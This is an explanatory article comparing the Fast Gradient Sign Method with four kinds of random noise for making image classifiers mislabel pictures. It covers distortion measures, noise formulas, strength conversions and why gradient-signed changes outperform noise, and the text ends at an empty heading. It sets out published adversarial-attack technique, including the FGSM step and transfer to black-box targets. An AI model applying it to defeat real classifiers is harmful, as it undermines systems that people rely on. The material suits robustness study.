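# The Fast Gradient Sign Method compared with Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise for fooling image classifiers

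## What does it mean to fool an image classifier, and how is the change to a picture measured?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. To fool it is to change the picture so that the program mislabels it while a person still recognizes what it shows. Fooling classifiers is an older idea than modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists 2004 work on spam filters among the early cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It dates an effective method against neural networks to 2013, when two groups independently used the gradient, which gives the rate at which a classifier's error changes as each number in its input changes.

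The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a quick, simple method that builds on that work. In a single step, it moves every number in the picture up or down by the same small amount, epsilon (ε), in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. Random noise can also make a classifier fail, without calculating these directions. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed random value to every number in the picture. Poisson noise imitates the uneven arrival of photons at a camera sensor, salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered values black or white, and speckle noise grows with the brightness of each pixel.

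An adversarial example is an input that somebody has designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, even if the input is not special in itself. On that view, the grain from a cheap camera is an attack only if somebody adds it on purpose. The neutral word for the change, whether computed or random, is perturbation.

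### A picture as a list of numbers

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that common file formats such as PNG and JPG use 8-bit integers for these numbers. Each is therefore a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full strength). A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these numbers.

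Many researchers divide every number by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) does this, and treats a colour picture of height *h* and width *w* as a single vector of 3*hw* numbers. A change of 8 levels then appears as 8/255, or about 0.031. A noise strength of 20 in one paper and 0.078 in another may be the same noise, so comparing published strengths requires checking which scale each paper uses.

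The file format also limits perturbations. Pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit, which is called clipping, so noise on a mostly white or mostly black picture is weaker than its nominal strength. Software also rounds fractional values, which erases any change of less than half a level. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* warns that rounding could make the classifier's prediction correct again.

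### From numbers to labels and confidences

The classifier passes the list through layers of arithmetic and arrives at one raw score, or logit, for each label it knows. AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, takes in 150,528 numbers and ends with scores for 1,000 labels. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

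$$y_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the label with the largest $y_i$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose a classifier with only three labels, cat, dog and fox, gives a photograph of a cat logits of 5, 2 and 1. The confidences are then about 94%, 5% and 2%. If a perturbation shifts the logits to 3, 3.2 and 1, the confidences become roughly 42%, 52% and 6%, and the answer changes to "dog". A smaller perturbation could lower the confidence in "cat" considerably without changing the answer. The formula does not guarantee that answers given with 94% confidence are right 94% of the time.

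Because the values must add up to 1, a plain classifier always has a top label. It will still output one of its 1,000 categories for a picture of a blank wall, unless its designers have included a category for "none of these". An object detector is used to find objects within a larger picture. It proposes many rectangular boxes, scores the contents of each, and discards those that score below a cut-off. If no boxes remain, it reports nothing. NIST calls detectors the harder target, because an attack has to succeed in several boxes of different scales at once. But an attacker who only wants to hide an object does not need to produce any particular wrong label.

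The cut-off also makes results harder to interpret, because a larger fall in the score can have a smaller visible effect. With a cut-off of 50%, an object whose score falls from 52% to 48% disappears from the output, while one whose score falls from 98% to 55% remains.

### What counts as success

Studies count three outcomes as success, though they are not equally strong: the classifier keeps the right label with lower confidence, it switches to a wrong label, or, if it is a detector, it finds nothing. All three occur in a small experiment on browser icons in *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (Yu, Tuttle and colleagues, 2020).

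Lower confidence is the weakest of these. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) list it first among four goals an attacker may have, followed by any wrong label, a specific wrong label, and a specific wrong label for a specific starting picture. Later research mostly passed over the first goal, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, noted that the literature did not explore it. This is understandable, because a classifier whose confidence in "cat" falls from 98% to 82% still labels the picture "cat", and anyone who relies on the label alone will notice no difference. The drop matters when someone acts on the score, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

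A classifier is usually considered fooled when it assigns a wrong label, but which errors count depends on the attacker's goal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs classified as harmless, and not the reverse. Random noise cannot be aimed at a chosen label, so a fair comparison with FGSM is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts.

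*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 classifiers, defines the success rate of an untargeted attack as the share of altered pictures whose predicted label differs from the true one. By itself, that definition also counts mistakes that the classifier was already making before the pictures were altered. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) avoids this problem by starting with pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean pictures correctly, but only 50 after noise is added. Its error rate is now 50%, but the noise caused errors in only 30 of the 80 pictures it had labelled correctly, or 37.5%, assuming the noise corrected none of the original mistakes.

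A definition of fooling a classifier also needs a condition on how people see the changed picture. Painting the whole picture black defeats any classifier, but nobody would call that fooling it. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two forms of the condition. An indistinguishable perturbation is one that a person cannot detect, even when comparing the result with the original. A content-preserving perturbation can be as visible as one likes, provided the picture still clearly shows the same thing. Their example of the second is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers will put up with odd cropping and other obvious changes as long as they can watch the fight.

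The looser condition is the sensible one for a comparison that includes noise, because Gaussian noise strong enough to make a classifier err is often plainly visible, and the strict condition would exclude it. A perturbation that people hardly notice is still better than one they merely tolerate. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) also illustrates the reverse error, in which a classifier assigns a label with at least 99.6% confidence to a pattern that means nothing to a person. Such patterns don't meet the condition on human perception, because people can't recognize anything in them to begin with.

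### Measuring the change

To compare perturbations one needs a number for their size. Write $x_i$ for the original values, $x'_i$ for the altered ones, $v_i = x'_i - x_i$ for the change in each, and $n$ for how many values there are. Four measures cover most of what studies report:

$$L_\infty = \max_i |v_i| \qquad\qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2} = \frac{L_2}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}}$$

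$L_\infty$ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. $L_2$ is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two pictures when each is treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. $L_2$ grows with the number of pixels, so a large picture and a small one with the same visible grain have different $L_2$ values. The root mean square (RMS) change removes that dependence by averaging the squared changes before taking the square root. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolkit for testing classifiers, computes the square of this measure, the mean squared distance, on values scaled by their allowed range. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the RMS change on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and doubling the RMS change lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

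Carlini and Wagner describe $L_2$ as the "root-mean-square" distance, but their formula does not divide by $n$, the number of values in the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, $L_2$ is √150,528, or about 388, times the root-mean-square distance.

If every one of the 150,528 values moves by exactly 8 levels and none hits the limits of 0 and 255, the largest change and the RMS change are both 8 levels. $L_2$ is 8 × √150,528, about 3,104 levels, or 12.2 on the scale from 0 to 1. The PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/8), about 30.1 dB. If every value moves by 20 levels, the PSNR falls to about 22.1 dB.

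Very different perturbations can have the same RMS change of 8. The table shows the calculation for a picture of the same size, assumed to be a uniform mid-grey so that clipping has no effect.

| Perturbation | Values changed | Largest change ($L_\infty$) | RMS change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 levels, as in FGSM with ε = 8 | 100% | 8 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 | about 95% after rounding | typically about 37 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
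| Scattered values turn black or white | about 0.4% | 128 | 8 | 30.1 dB |

The choice of measure can thus decide the comparison in advance. If no value may change by more than 8 levels, FGSM can change every value by the full 8. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of less than 2, because among so many random draws a few are always extreme. Salt-and-pepper noise could hardly be used at all. RMS change treats the five methods more evenly, but, as *$L_p$-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes for $L_2$, it measures overall distortion without limiting how many pixels change or how the change is spread among them. For salt-and-pepper noise, the share of altered pixels is therefore useful too. A related measure, $L_0$, counts those pixels.

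All of these measures also ignore the direction of the change. Adding 8 levels to every value makes the picture slightly brighter. Adding 8 to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest produces a fine grain. FGSM can also add or subtract 8, but it uses the classifier to choose the sign for each value. The three results have the same $L_\infty$, the same $L_2$ and the same PSNR. Changes of equal measured size can still affect a classifier or a viewer differently, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to people.

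Experimenters can use a measure of size in two ways, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives a formula for each. They can set a limit on the size and look for the change that raises the classifier's error most, or they can choose a particular wrong label and look for the smallest change that produces it. With noise, the first means choosing a strength and counting the mistakes, and the second means increasing the strength until the label changes. Perturbations may rank differently at different strengths, so testing each method at only one strength gives weak evidence about which fools a classifier best.

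### What the attacker knows

The five perturbations also differ in how much the attacker must know about the system. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to submit pictures and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training.

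FGSM needs the gradient, and computing it directly requires the classifier's architecture and weights. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. Carrying a perturbation over from one classifier to another is called transfer, and NIST counts it among the black-box methods. Random noise requires no network, and anyone with an image editor can add it, but finding the weakest noise that still works takes repeated trials against the target or a similar classifier.

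The question is which of the five perturbations causes the most classification errors with the least visible change to the picture. Any comparison has to specify the size of the change and the degree of access to the classifier.

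## What do Gaussian, Poisson, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise each do to an image?

All four kinds of random noise occur in real imaging equipment. People can also add them to an image using formulas that imitate the equipment, each with one setting for the strength. The formulas differ mainly in how the noise depends on each pixel's brightness.

In the formulas, $u$ is the original value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and $x$ is the value after the noise. In a colour picture, each formula applies separately to the red, green and blue values. Cohen and Gilmore (2026) corrupt their test pictures this way in *ConwayNet*. The examples follow three pixels: a dark one with $u$ = 0.1 (about level 26 of 255), a mid-grey one with $u$ = 0.5 (about level 128) and a white one with $u$ = 1. The noise strengths in the examples, derived after the four models, all produce an RMS change of 20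 levels in a picture whose brightness is spread evenly from black to white.

### Gaussian noise

$$x = u + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $n$ is a random value drawn separately for every number in the picture. The values follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the standard deviation σ sets its width. With σ at 20 levels, about 68% of the numbers move by less than 20 levels and about 5% move by more than 40. The noise itself doesn't depend on brightness, so the dark, mid-grey and white pixels all receive noise with the same σ of 20 levels. The result is a fine, even grain. In a colour picture the grain is coloured, because the three channels of a pixel receive different random values.

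One physical source is heat. Conductors in a camera sensor release some charge through thermal agitation even when no light falls on them, as Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) explain in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, and fluctuations in this background current can dominate the noise in poor light. The Gaussian model is also popular because, by the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent errors approaches a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual errors behave. But Azzari and colleagues point out that the theorem justifies only the bell shape, not the assumption that errors are equally large everywhere and independent from one pixel to the next. In real sensors they often are neither.

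This matters when one treats results for artificial Gaussian noise as results for bad photographs. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, photographed 50 scenes with four consumer cameras, each scene once at a low ISO (little amplification, hardly any noise) and once at a higher one. Several noise-removal programs that had beaten an older method, BM3D, on artificial Gaussian noise did worse than BM3D on real noise. They also found that consumer cameras produce considerably weaker noise than researchers usually add in such experiments. Their study is about removing noise, and a classifier might react differently, but there is no reason to assume that it does.

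Some image libraries ask for the variance σ² instead of σ, so a setting of 0.01 means a σ of 0.1, or 25.5 levels.

### Poisson noise

Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, and their number varies from one exposure to the next even when the scene does not change. Engineers also call the result shot noise. To imitate it, a program converts brightness into an expected number of photons, draws a random count, and converts the count back:

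$$x = \frac{K}{\lambda}, \qquad K \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda u)$$

The setting λ is the average count at a white pixel. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so with λ = 81 the white pixel's count has a standard deviation of √81 = 9, and its brightness varies by 9 parts in 81, or about 28 levels. The mid-grey pixel has an expected count of 40.5 and varies by about 20 levels, and the dark pixel has an expected count of 8.1 and varies by about 9. A completely black pixel stays black, as Cohen and Gilmore note, because a count with a mean of zero is always zero.

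So the noise changes bright pixels by more levels than dark ones. But it is weakest relative to the pixel's own brightness in the white pixel, at 11% of its value, compared with 16% for the mid-grey pixel and 35% for the dark one. This is why shadows can look grainy even though their values change very little.

Unlike σ, λ gets larger as the noise gets weaker. At λ = 8,100 the white pixel has a count of 8,100 ± 90, a variation of about 1%, or less than 3 levels. On a camera, a high λ corresponds to a low ISO setting and a cleaner picture, according to *Image Restoration with Signal-dependent Camera Noise* (2012). Some authors use 1/λ instead, such as the parameter *a* in the chapter by Azzari and colleagues, so a larger *a* means more noise.

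Because counts are whole numbers, Poisson noise also makes the brightness scale coarser. With λ = 81, the possible values are about 3 levels apart, which hardly matters. With λ = 3, the strongest of the five Poisson settings in the ImageNet-C benchmark, the valid range contains only four possible values: 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

The Poisson distribution closely resembles a Gaussian except at very low counts. Azzari and colleagues find the match fairly good even at an average count of 5. The software described in Lehmann's *Noise simulation* (2010), which simulates all four noises, switches to the Gaussian formula for averages above 50. For most pixels, Poisson noise is therefore practically Gaussian noise with a standard deviation that grows with the square root of the brightness.

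Real sensors combine Gaussian and Poisson noise. Azzari and colleagues took 30 raw images of the same still scene with a smartphone sensor at ISO 1250 and measured how much each pixel varied. On a scale of 255 levels, the standard deviation was about 3.6 levels for pixels with an average value of 0.025, 9.5 levels at 0.3 and 13.7 levels at 0.7. The noise in the middle and bright pixels was about as strong as Poisson noise with λ between 200 and 250, which is weaker than in the example above. Near white, at 0.95, the standard deviation fell to 12.5 levels because the sensor could not record anything brighter than its maximum.

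The variance of Poisson noise is proportional to brightness in raw sensor values, which are proportional to the amount of light. Cameras process these values non-linearly before saving an ordinary picture file, so adding Poisson noise to a JPG only approximates how a dim exposure of the same scene would have looked.

### Salt-and-pepper noise

$$x = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2 \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

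Salt-and-pepper noise imitates damage to individual values in an image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C, mentions bit errors as a cause, and Cohen and Gilmore give dead pixels as another. The noise hits values regardless of what they are and completely replaces the ones it hits.

With $p$ = 1.8%, the noise selects about 2,800 of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel picture and leaves the rest unchanged. A mid-grey value has a 0.9% chance of turning black and the same chance of turning white, a jump of about 128 levels either way. The dark pixel either rises by about 229 levels or falls by 26, which is why salt is much easier to see than pepper on a dark background.

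Salt-and-pepper noise replaces a share $p$ of an image's values with black or white, each equally often. If a value is already black or white, the noise leaves it unchanged half the time, so in a purely black-and-white image only $p$/2 of the values change on average.

Programs also differ in how they handle colour. Some apply the noise to each of the three channels separately, as the formula above does, so an affected pixel usually changes in only one channel and becomes a coloured dot. At $p$ = 1.8%, about 5.4% of the pixels then have at least one altered value. Other programs replace whole pixels, so 1.8% of them turn black or white, and the picture has fewer but starker dots. The RMS change is the same in both cases.

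### Speckle noise

Lasers, radar and medical ultrasound all send out waves that are in step with one another. When such waves bounce off a surface that is rough compared with their wavelength, the reflections arrive with slightly different delays, so that they reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. The image becomes grainy, and the variation is proportional to the local brightness. The usual formula is

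$$x = u + un = u(1 + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

With $s$ = 0.136, every pixel varies by 13.6% of its own value, which is about 3 levels for the dark pixel, 17 for the mid-grey one and 35 for the white one. Black again stays black. Speckle is even more concentrated in the bright areas than Poisson noise, because its standard deviation grows in proportion to brightness rather than to the square root of brightness.

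Some texts define speckle differently. Lehmann multiplies each pixel by a random number from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1, which is never negative and has a longer tail towards high values. For a given $s$, both definitions produce the same mean squared change before clipping, and at $s$ = 0.136 they give nearly the same picture. They differ more at higher strengths. At $s$ = 1, the default in Lehmann's software, the gamma distribution becomes an exponential one, which is what optical theory predicts for polarised laser light scattered from very many points. The Gaussian version at that strength would produce impossible negative brightnesses in about 16% of cases. A study that uses strong speckle noise should therefore state its formula.

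Neither formula reproduces the texture of real speckle very well, because both treat every pixel independently. In a laser image, the grain size depends on the optics, and a single grain can cover several pixels. Ordinary daylight photographs have no noticeable speckle because daylight mixes many wavelengths, whose speckle patterns average out.

### Clipping

Gaussian, Poisson and speckle noise can all push a value outside the valid range, and software then clips it. Plötz and Roth write this step as

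$$\text{clip}(y) = \min(\max(y, 0), 1),$$

and use it to model the saturation of a camera sensor. Salt-and-pepper noise needs no clipping, because it only ever produces 0 or 1.

Lehmann observed this loss of strength in his own test image, where Gaussian noise was visibly weaker in the dark zones. Clipping also introduces a bias, so the noise no longer averages zero. When Gaussian noise with σ = 20 is added to a black area, half of the draws are negative and clipping turns them into 0. The other half are positive and average about 16 levels, so the area becomes about 8 levels lighter overall. In general the shift is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, which also follows from the exact formula that Azzari and colleagues give for the average of a clipped value. A white area becomes 8 levels darker in the same way, so the difference between black and white shrinks from 255 levels to about 239. The dark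 pixel at level 26 is affected much less, because only about 10% of the draws would take it below zero, and its average rises by only 1 level.

Poisson and speckle noise don't change black pixels, so clipping biases only bright values. Salt-and-pepper noise has a small bias even without clipping, because it can only brighten black pixels and darken white ones. If it replaces a fraction $p$ of pixels, a pixel with value $u$ between 0 and 1 shifts by $p(\tfrac{1}{2} - u)$ on average.

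The table gives the figures, all in levels, for the strengths in the examples. The RMS columns leave out the effect of clipping, which the last two columns include.

| Noise | RMS change, dark pixel | RMS change, mid-grey pixel | RMS change, white pixel | Average shift of black | Average shift of white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 20 levels | 20 | 20 | 20 | +8 | −8 |
| Poisson, λ = 81 | 9 | 20 | 28 | 0 | −11 |
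| Salt-and-pepper, $p$ = 1.8% | 22 | 17 | 24 | +2 | −2 |
| Speckle, $s$ = 0.136 | 3 | 17 | 35 | 0 | −14 |

### Converting one strength into another

A fair comparison needs settings that change the picture equally, but σ = 20, λ = 81 and $p$ = 1.8% are not obviously related. We can compare them using the mean squared change, whose square root is the RMS change. For each type of noise, we calculate the average squared change of a pixel with brightness $u$, then average over the picture.

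For Gaussian noise the change is $n$ itself, and its average square is σ² at every pixel.

For Poisson noise, the count $K$ has variance $\lambda u$, so $K/\lambda$ has variance $\lambda u/\lambda^2 = u/\lambda$. The mean of $K/\lambda$ is $u$, so this variance is also the mean squared change. Averaged over the whole image, the mean squared change is $\text{mean}(u)/\lambda$.

Salt-and-pepper noise changes a value $u$ by $-u$ or $1-u$, each with probability $p/2$. Its mean squared change is $p\,[u^2 + (1-u)^2]/2$, averaged over the image. Speckle noise changes the value by $un$, so its mean squared change is $s^2 \times$ mean($u^2$).

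For FGSM the mean squared change is simply ε².

Now suppose that the brightness of the picture is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The mean of $u$ is then ½, and the means of $u^2$ and $(1-u)^2$ are both ⅓. Setting all the results equal gives

$$\varepsilon^2 = \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda} = \frac{p}{3} = \frac{s^2}{3}$$

For Gaussian noise, a σ of 20 levels is 20/255 = 0.0784 on the scale from 0 to 1, which squares to 0.00615. This gives λ = 1/(2 × 0.00615) ≈ 81 for Poisson noise, $p$ = 3 × 0.00615 ≈ 1.8% for salt-and-pepper noise and $s$ = √(3 × 0.00615) ≈ 0.136 for speckle noise. For FGSM, ε is 20 levels.

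Doubling the RMS change to 40 levels requires doubling σ, ε and $s$, quadrupling $p$ to about 7.4%, and cutting λ to a quarter, about 20. Doubling every setting would double the RMS change from Gaussian and speckle noise, but it would increase the change from salt-and-pepper noise by a factor of only 1.4 and reduce the change from Poisson noise.

These equivalents ignore clipping and assume a particular distribution of brightness. Rounding to whole levels matters much less, adding an error of about 0.3 levels. For a picture with evenly spread brightness, clipping lowers the RMS change from 20 levels to about 19 for Gaussian and Poisson noise and to a little over 18 for speckle. It also weakens FGSM, because a white value cannot get any brighter, but the RMS change stays above 19 if FGSM pushes about as many values up as down. Salt-and-pepper noise stays at 20. These differences are small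 enough to disregard in most comparisons.

The brightness of the picture matters more. The next table gives the settings that match Gaussian noise with σ = 20 levels in four kinds of picture, without clipping.

| Brightness of the picture | Poisson λ | Salt-and-pepper $p$ | Speckle $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the darker half, 0 to 0.5 | 41 | 1.8% | 0.27 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 81 | 1.8% | 0.136 |
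| Spread evenly over the brighter half, 0.5 to 1 | 122 | 1.8% | 0.10 |
| Mid-grey throughout | 81 | 2.5% | 0.157 |

Speckle must be more than twice as strong in the dark picture as in the bright one, because the dark picture has so little brightness to multiply. A fixed speckle setting therefore changes some pictures in a test set much more than others, while a fixed σ changes them all by nearly the same amount. The salt-and-pepper figure is the same in the first three rows because its formula is symmetrical about mid-grey.

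Lehmann added each of the four noises separately to one CT scan and adjusted them until every version had the same PSNR, which he gives as 20 dB. The Gaussian noise had a σ of 22.8 levels. In an image with evenly spread brightness, matching it would take a λ of about 63, a $p$ of 2.4% and an $s$ of 0.155. Lehmann's settings amount to a λ of about 38, a $p$ of 1.6% and an $s$ of 0.24. His λ is lower and his $s$ higher because the scan is mostly dark. His $p$ is probably lower because clipping removes some of the Gaussian noise from the black areas, leaving less for the other noises to match. With a peak value of 255, a σ of 22.8 gives a PSNR of at least 21 dB, not 20 dB, but the comparison only requires the four versions to have equal PSNR.

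The conversion is least accurate for pictures that are entirely black and white, such as printed text or simple line art. Every value is at a limit, so clipping cancels half of the Gaussian draws, and noise with a nominal σ of 20 levels has an actual RMS change of about 14. Salt-and-pepper noise produces the same RMS change with a $p$ of only 0.6%, a third of the figure for evenly spread brightness. For such pictures, measuring the RMS change on the finished files is safer than using the conversion.

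## Why does the Fast Gradient Sign Method need so much less change than random noise?

Gaussian noise with σ = 20 levels and FGSM with ε = 20 levels change a picture by the same RMS amount, but FGSM affects a classifier much more because of the signs of its changes. Noise raises or lowers each value at random, while FGSM moves every value in the direction that increases the classifier's error. For the simplest kind of classifier and a picture with 150,528 values, the effect of FGSM can be 388 times as large as that of noise. Real networks are more complicated, and researchers partly disagree about how well the simple case describes them.

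### The loss and its gradient

Training a classifier requires a number for how wrong its answer is, which researchers call the loss. For image classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label:

$$J = -\ln y_{\text{correct}}$$

When the confidence in "cat" falls from 94% to 42%, as in the earlier example with three labels, the loss rises from under 0.1 to almost 0.9.

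The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value. An entry of +0.03 means that raising that value by one level raises the loss by about 0.03. Finding all 150,528 entries by trial and error would take about one run of the network per entry. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, finds them all in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image so that the loss rises.

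### The best step when no value may move by more than ε

Write $g_i$ for the entries of the gradient and $\eta_i$ for the change to each value. For small changes,

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

This is the linearised loss, which assumes that the gradient stays the same over the whole step. Each term in the sum involves only one value, so we can maximise the terms separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best change within the limit is +ε, and if $g_i$ is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. The best altered picture is therefore

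$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

where $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient. The total increase in the linearised loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, or $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ stands for the sum of the absolute values.

Suppose a picture had only three values, with loss gradients of 0.03, −0.002 and 0.01 per level. With ε = 8, FGSM changes them by +8, −8 and +8 levels, and the loss rises by 8 × 0.042 = 0.336. The second value has little effect on the loss, but FGSM still moves it by the full 8 levels, because ε limits only the largest change, and moving one value less would not allow another to move more.

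### The original results

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on several small classifiers. Most of their figures come from MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each label, mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a neural network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

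These figures are now of historical interest. An ε of 0.25 is a large change, equal to 64 levels, with a PSNR of about 12 dB. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and that people can easily read the altered digits. The same change would degrade a photograph much more. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they demonstrated the method on a single picture, with an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

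Attacks that repeat the step have superseded FGSM for attackers who have the network itself. I-FGSM divides ε into several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, and projected gradient descent (PGD) works in much the same way. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021) used six popular relatives of FGSM as baselines in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, and all six take repeated steps. In their tests, I-FGSM with ε = 16 levels and ten steps fooled the four networks it attacked directly on 99.5 to 100% of 1,000 pictures. They note that repeating the step strengthens the direct attack but makes it transfer less well to other networks.

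### How small changes add up

The comparison with noise is easiest to make for a classifier that computes one weighted sum of its inputs, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and gives the correct label as long as $s$ is positive. A perturbation must push $s$ below zero to fool it.

FGSM lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so the score always falls by

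$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Gaussian noise of the same RMS size has σ = ε. It changes the score by $\sum_i w_i n_i$, which is a sum of independent normal values and therefore normal itself. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$$

Half of the random draws raise the score and make the classifier more certain of the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly note that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction, and in many cases lowers the loss.

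For the four weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is 1.2 and $\lVert w\rVert_2$ is about 0.68. At a strength of 8 levels, FGSM lowers the score by 9.6, while Gaussian noise typically raises or lowers it by 5.4. FGSM's advantage is less than twofold here because there are so few values.

The ratio of $\lVert w\rVert_1$ to $\lVert w\rVert_2$ grows with the number of values, $n$. If all the weights have the same absolute value $a$, then $\lVert w\rVert_1 = na$ and $\lVert w\rVert_2 = \sqrt{n}\,a$, so the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388. The changes from FGSM all push the score the same way, so their combined effect grows in proportion to $n$, while random changes mostly cancel and their combined effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

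Noise that randomly adds or subtracts exactly ε at each pixel value has the same largest change and the same RMS change as FGSM, but its signs are random. Across 150,528 values, the share of correct signs is typically 50%, give or take about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 100% for FGSM. Even an attack with only 51% of the signs correct would shift an equally weighted score by almost eight times as much as the random noise typically does.

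Equal weights are the most favourable case for FGSM. Cheng and colleagues give the general formula for the angle θ between a gradient and its sign pattern:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

For a linear score, the gradient is proportional to $w$, so the advantage of FGSM over noise, √n × cos θ, depends on how evenly the weights are spread.

| Weights of a score over 150,528 values | Shift from FGSM divided by typical shift from Gaussian noise |
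|---|---|
| All equally large | 388 |
| Spread in a bell curve around zero | about 310 |
| Equally large for 1% of the values, zero for the rest | about 39 |
| Zero for all values but one | 1 |

FGSM loses efficiency because the limit applies to the largest change. If the limit applied to the RMS change instead, the best step would follow the gradient itself, with larger changes where the entries are larger, and its advantage over noise would be √n for any set of weights. Cheng and colleagues tested this idea in repeated-step attacks by replacing the sign with a scaled copy of the gradient. Their better version of I-FGSM raised the rate of fooling networks it had no access to by an average of 18.7 percentage points.

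The ratio of shifts also determines how much noise it takes to cause errors. Suppose all weights are equally large and FGSM just reaches the decision boundary, where the label changes, with an ε of 0.1 levels. Ignoring clipping and rounding, Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 17 levels to cause errors in 1% of draws and about 39 levels for 16%. The error rate would stay below 50% at any σ, because half of the draws move the score away from the boundary. FGSM causes an error every time once ε is large enough.

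Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, constructed an example in which a linear classifier weights every pixel equally. Each picture contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the pictures with a vertical line are very slightly brighter throughout. A person tells them apart by the line's direction. A linear classifier can't detect direction in these pictures, but it can sort them perfectly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels.

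Suppose a classifier correctly sorts grey pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into two classes by average brightness. Each class differs from the dividing brightness by 0.01, or about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale. FGSM with ε = 0.01 darkens or brightens the whole picture just enough to reach the boundary, and the change is almost invisible. Gaussian noise without clipping would need a σ of 2.24, more than twice the entire range from black to white, to cause errors in 16% of draws.

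### Poisson, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise

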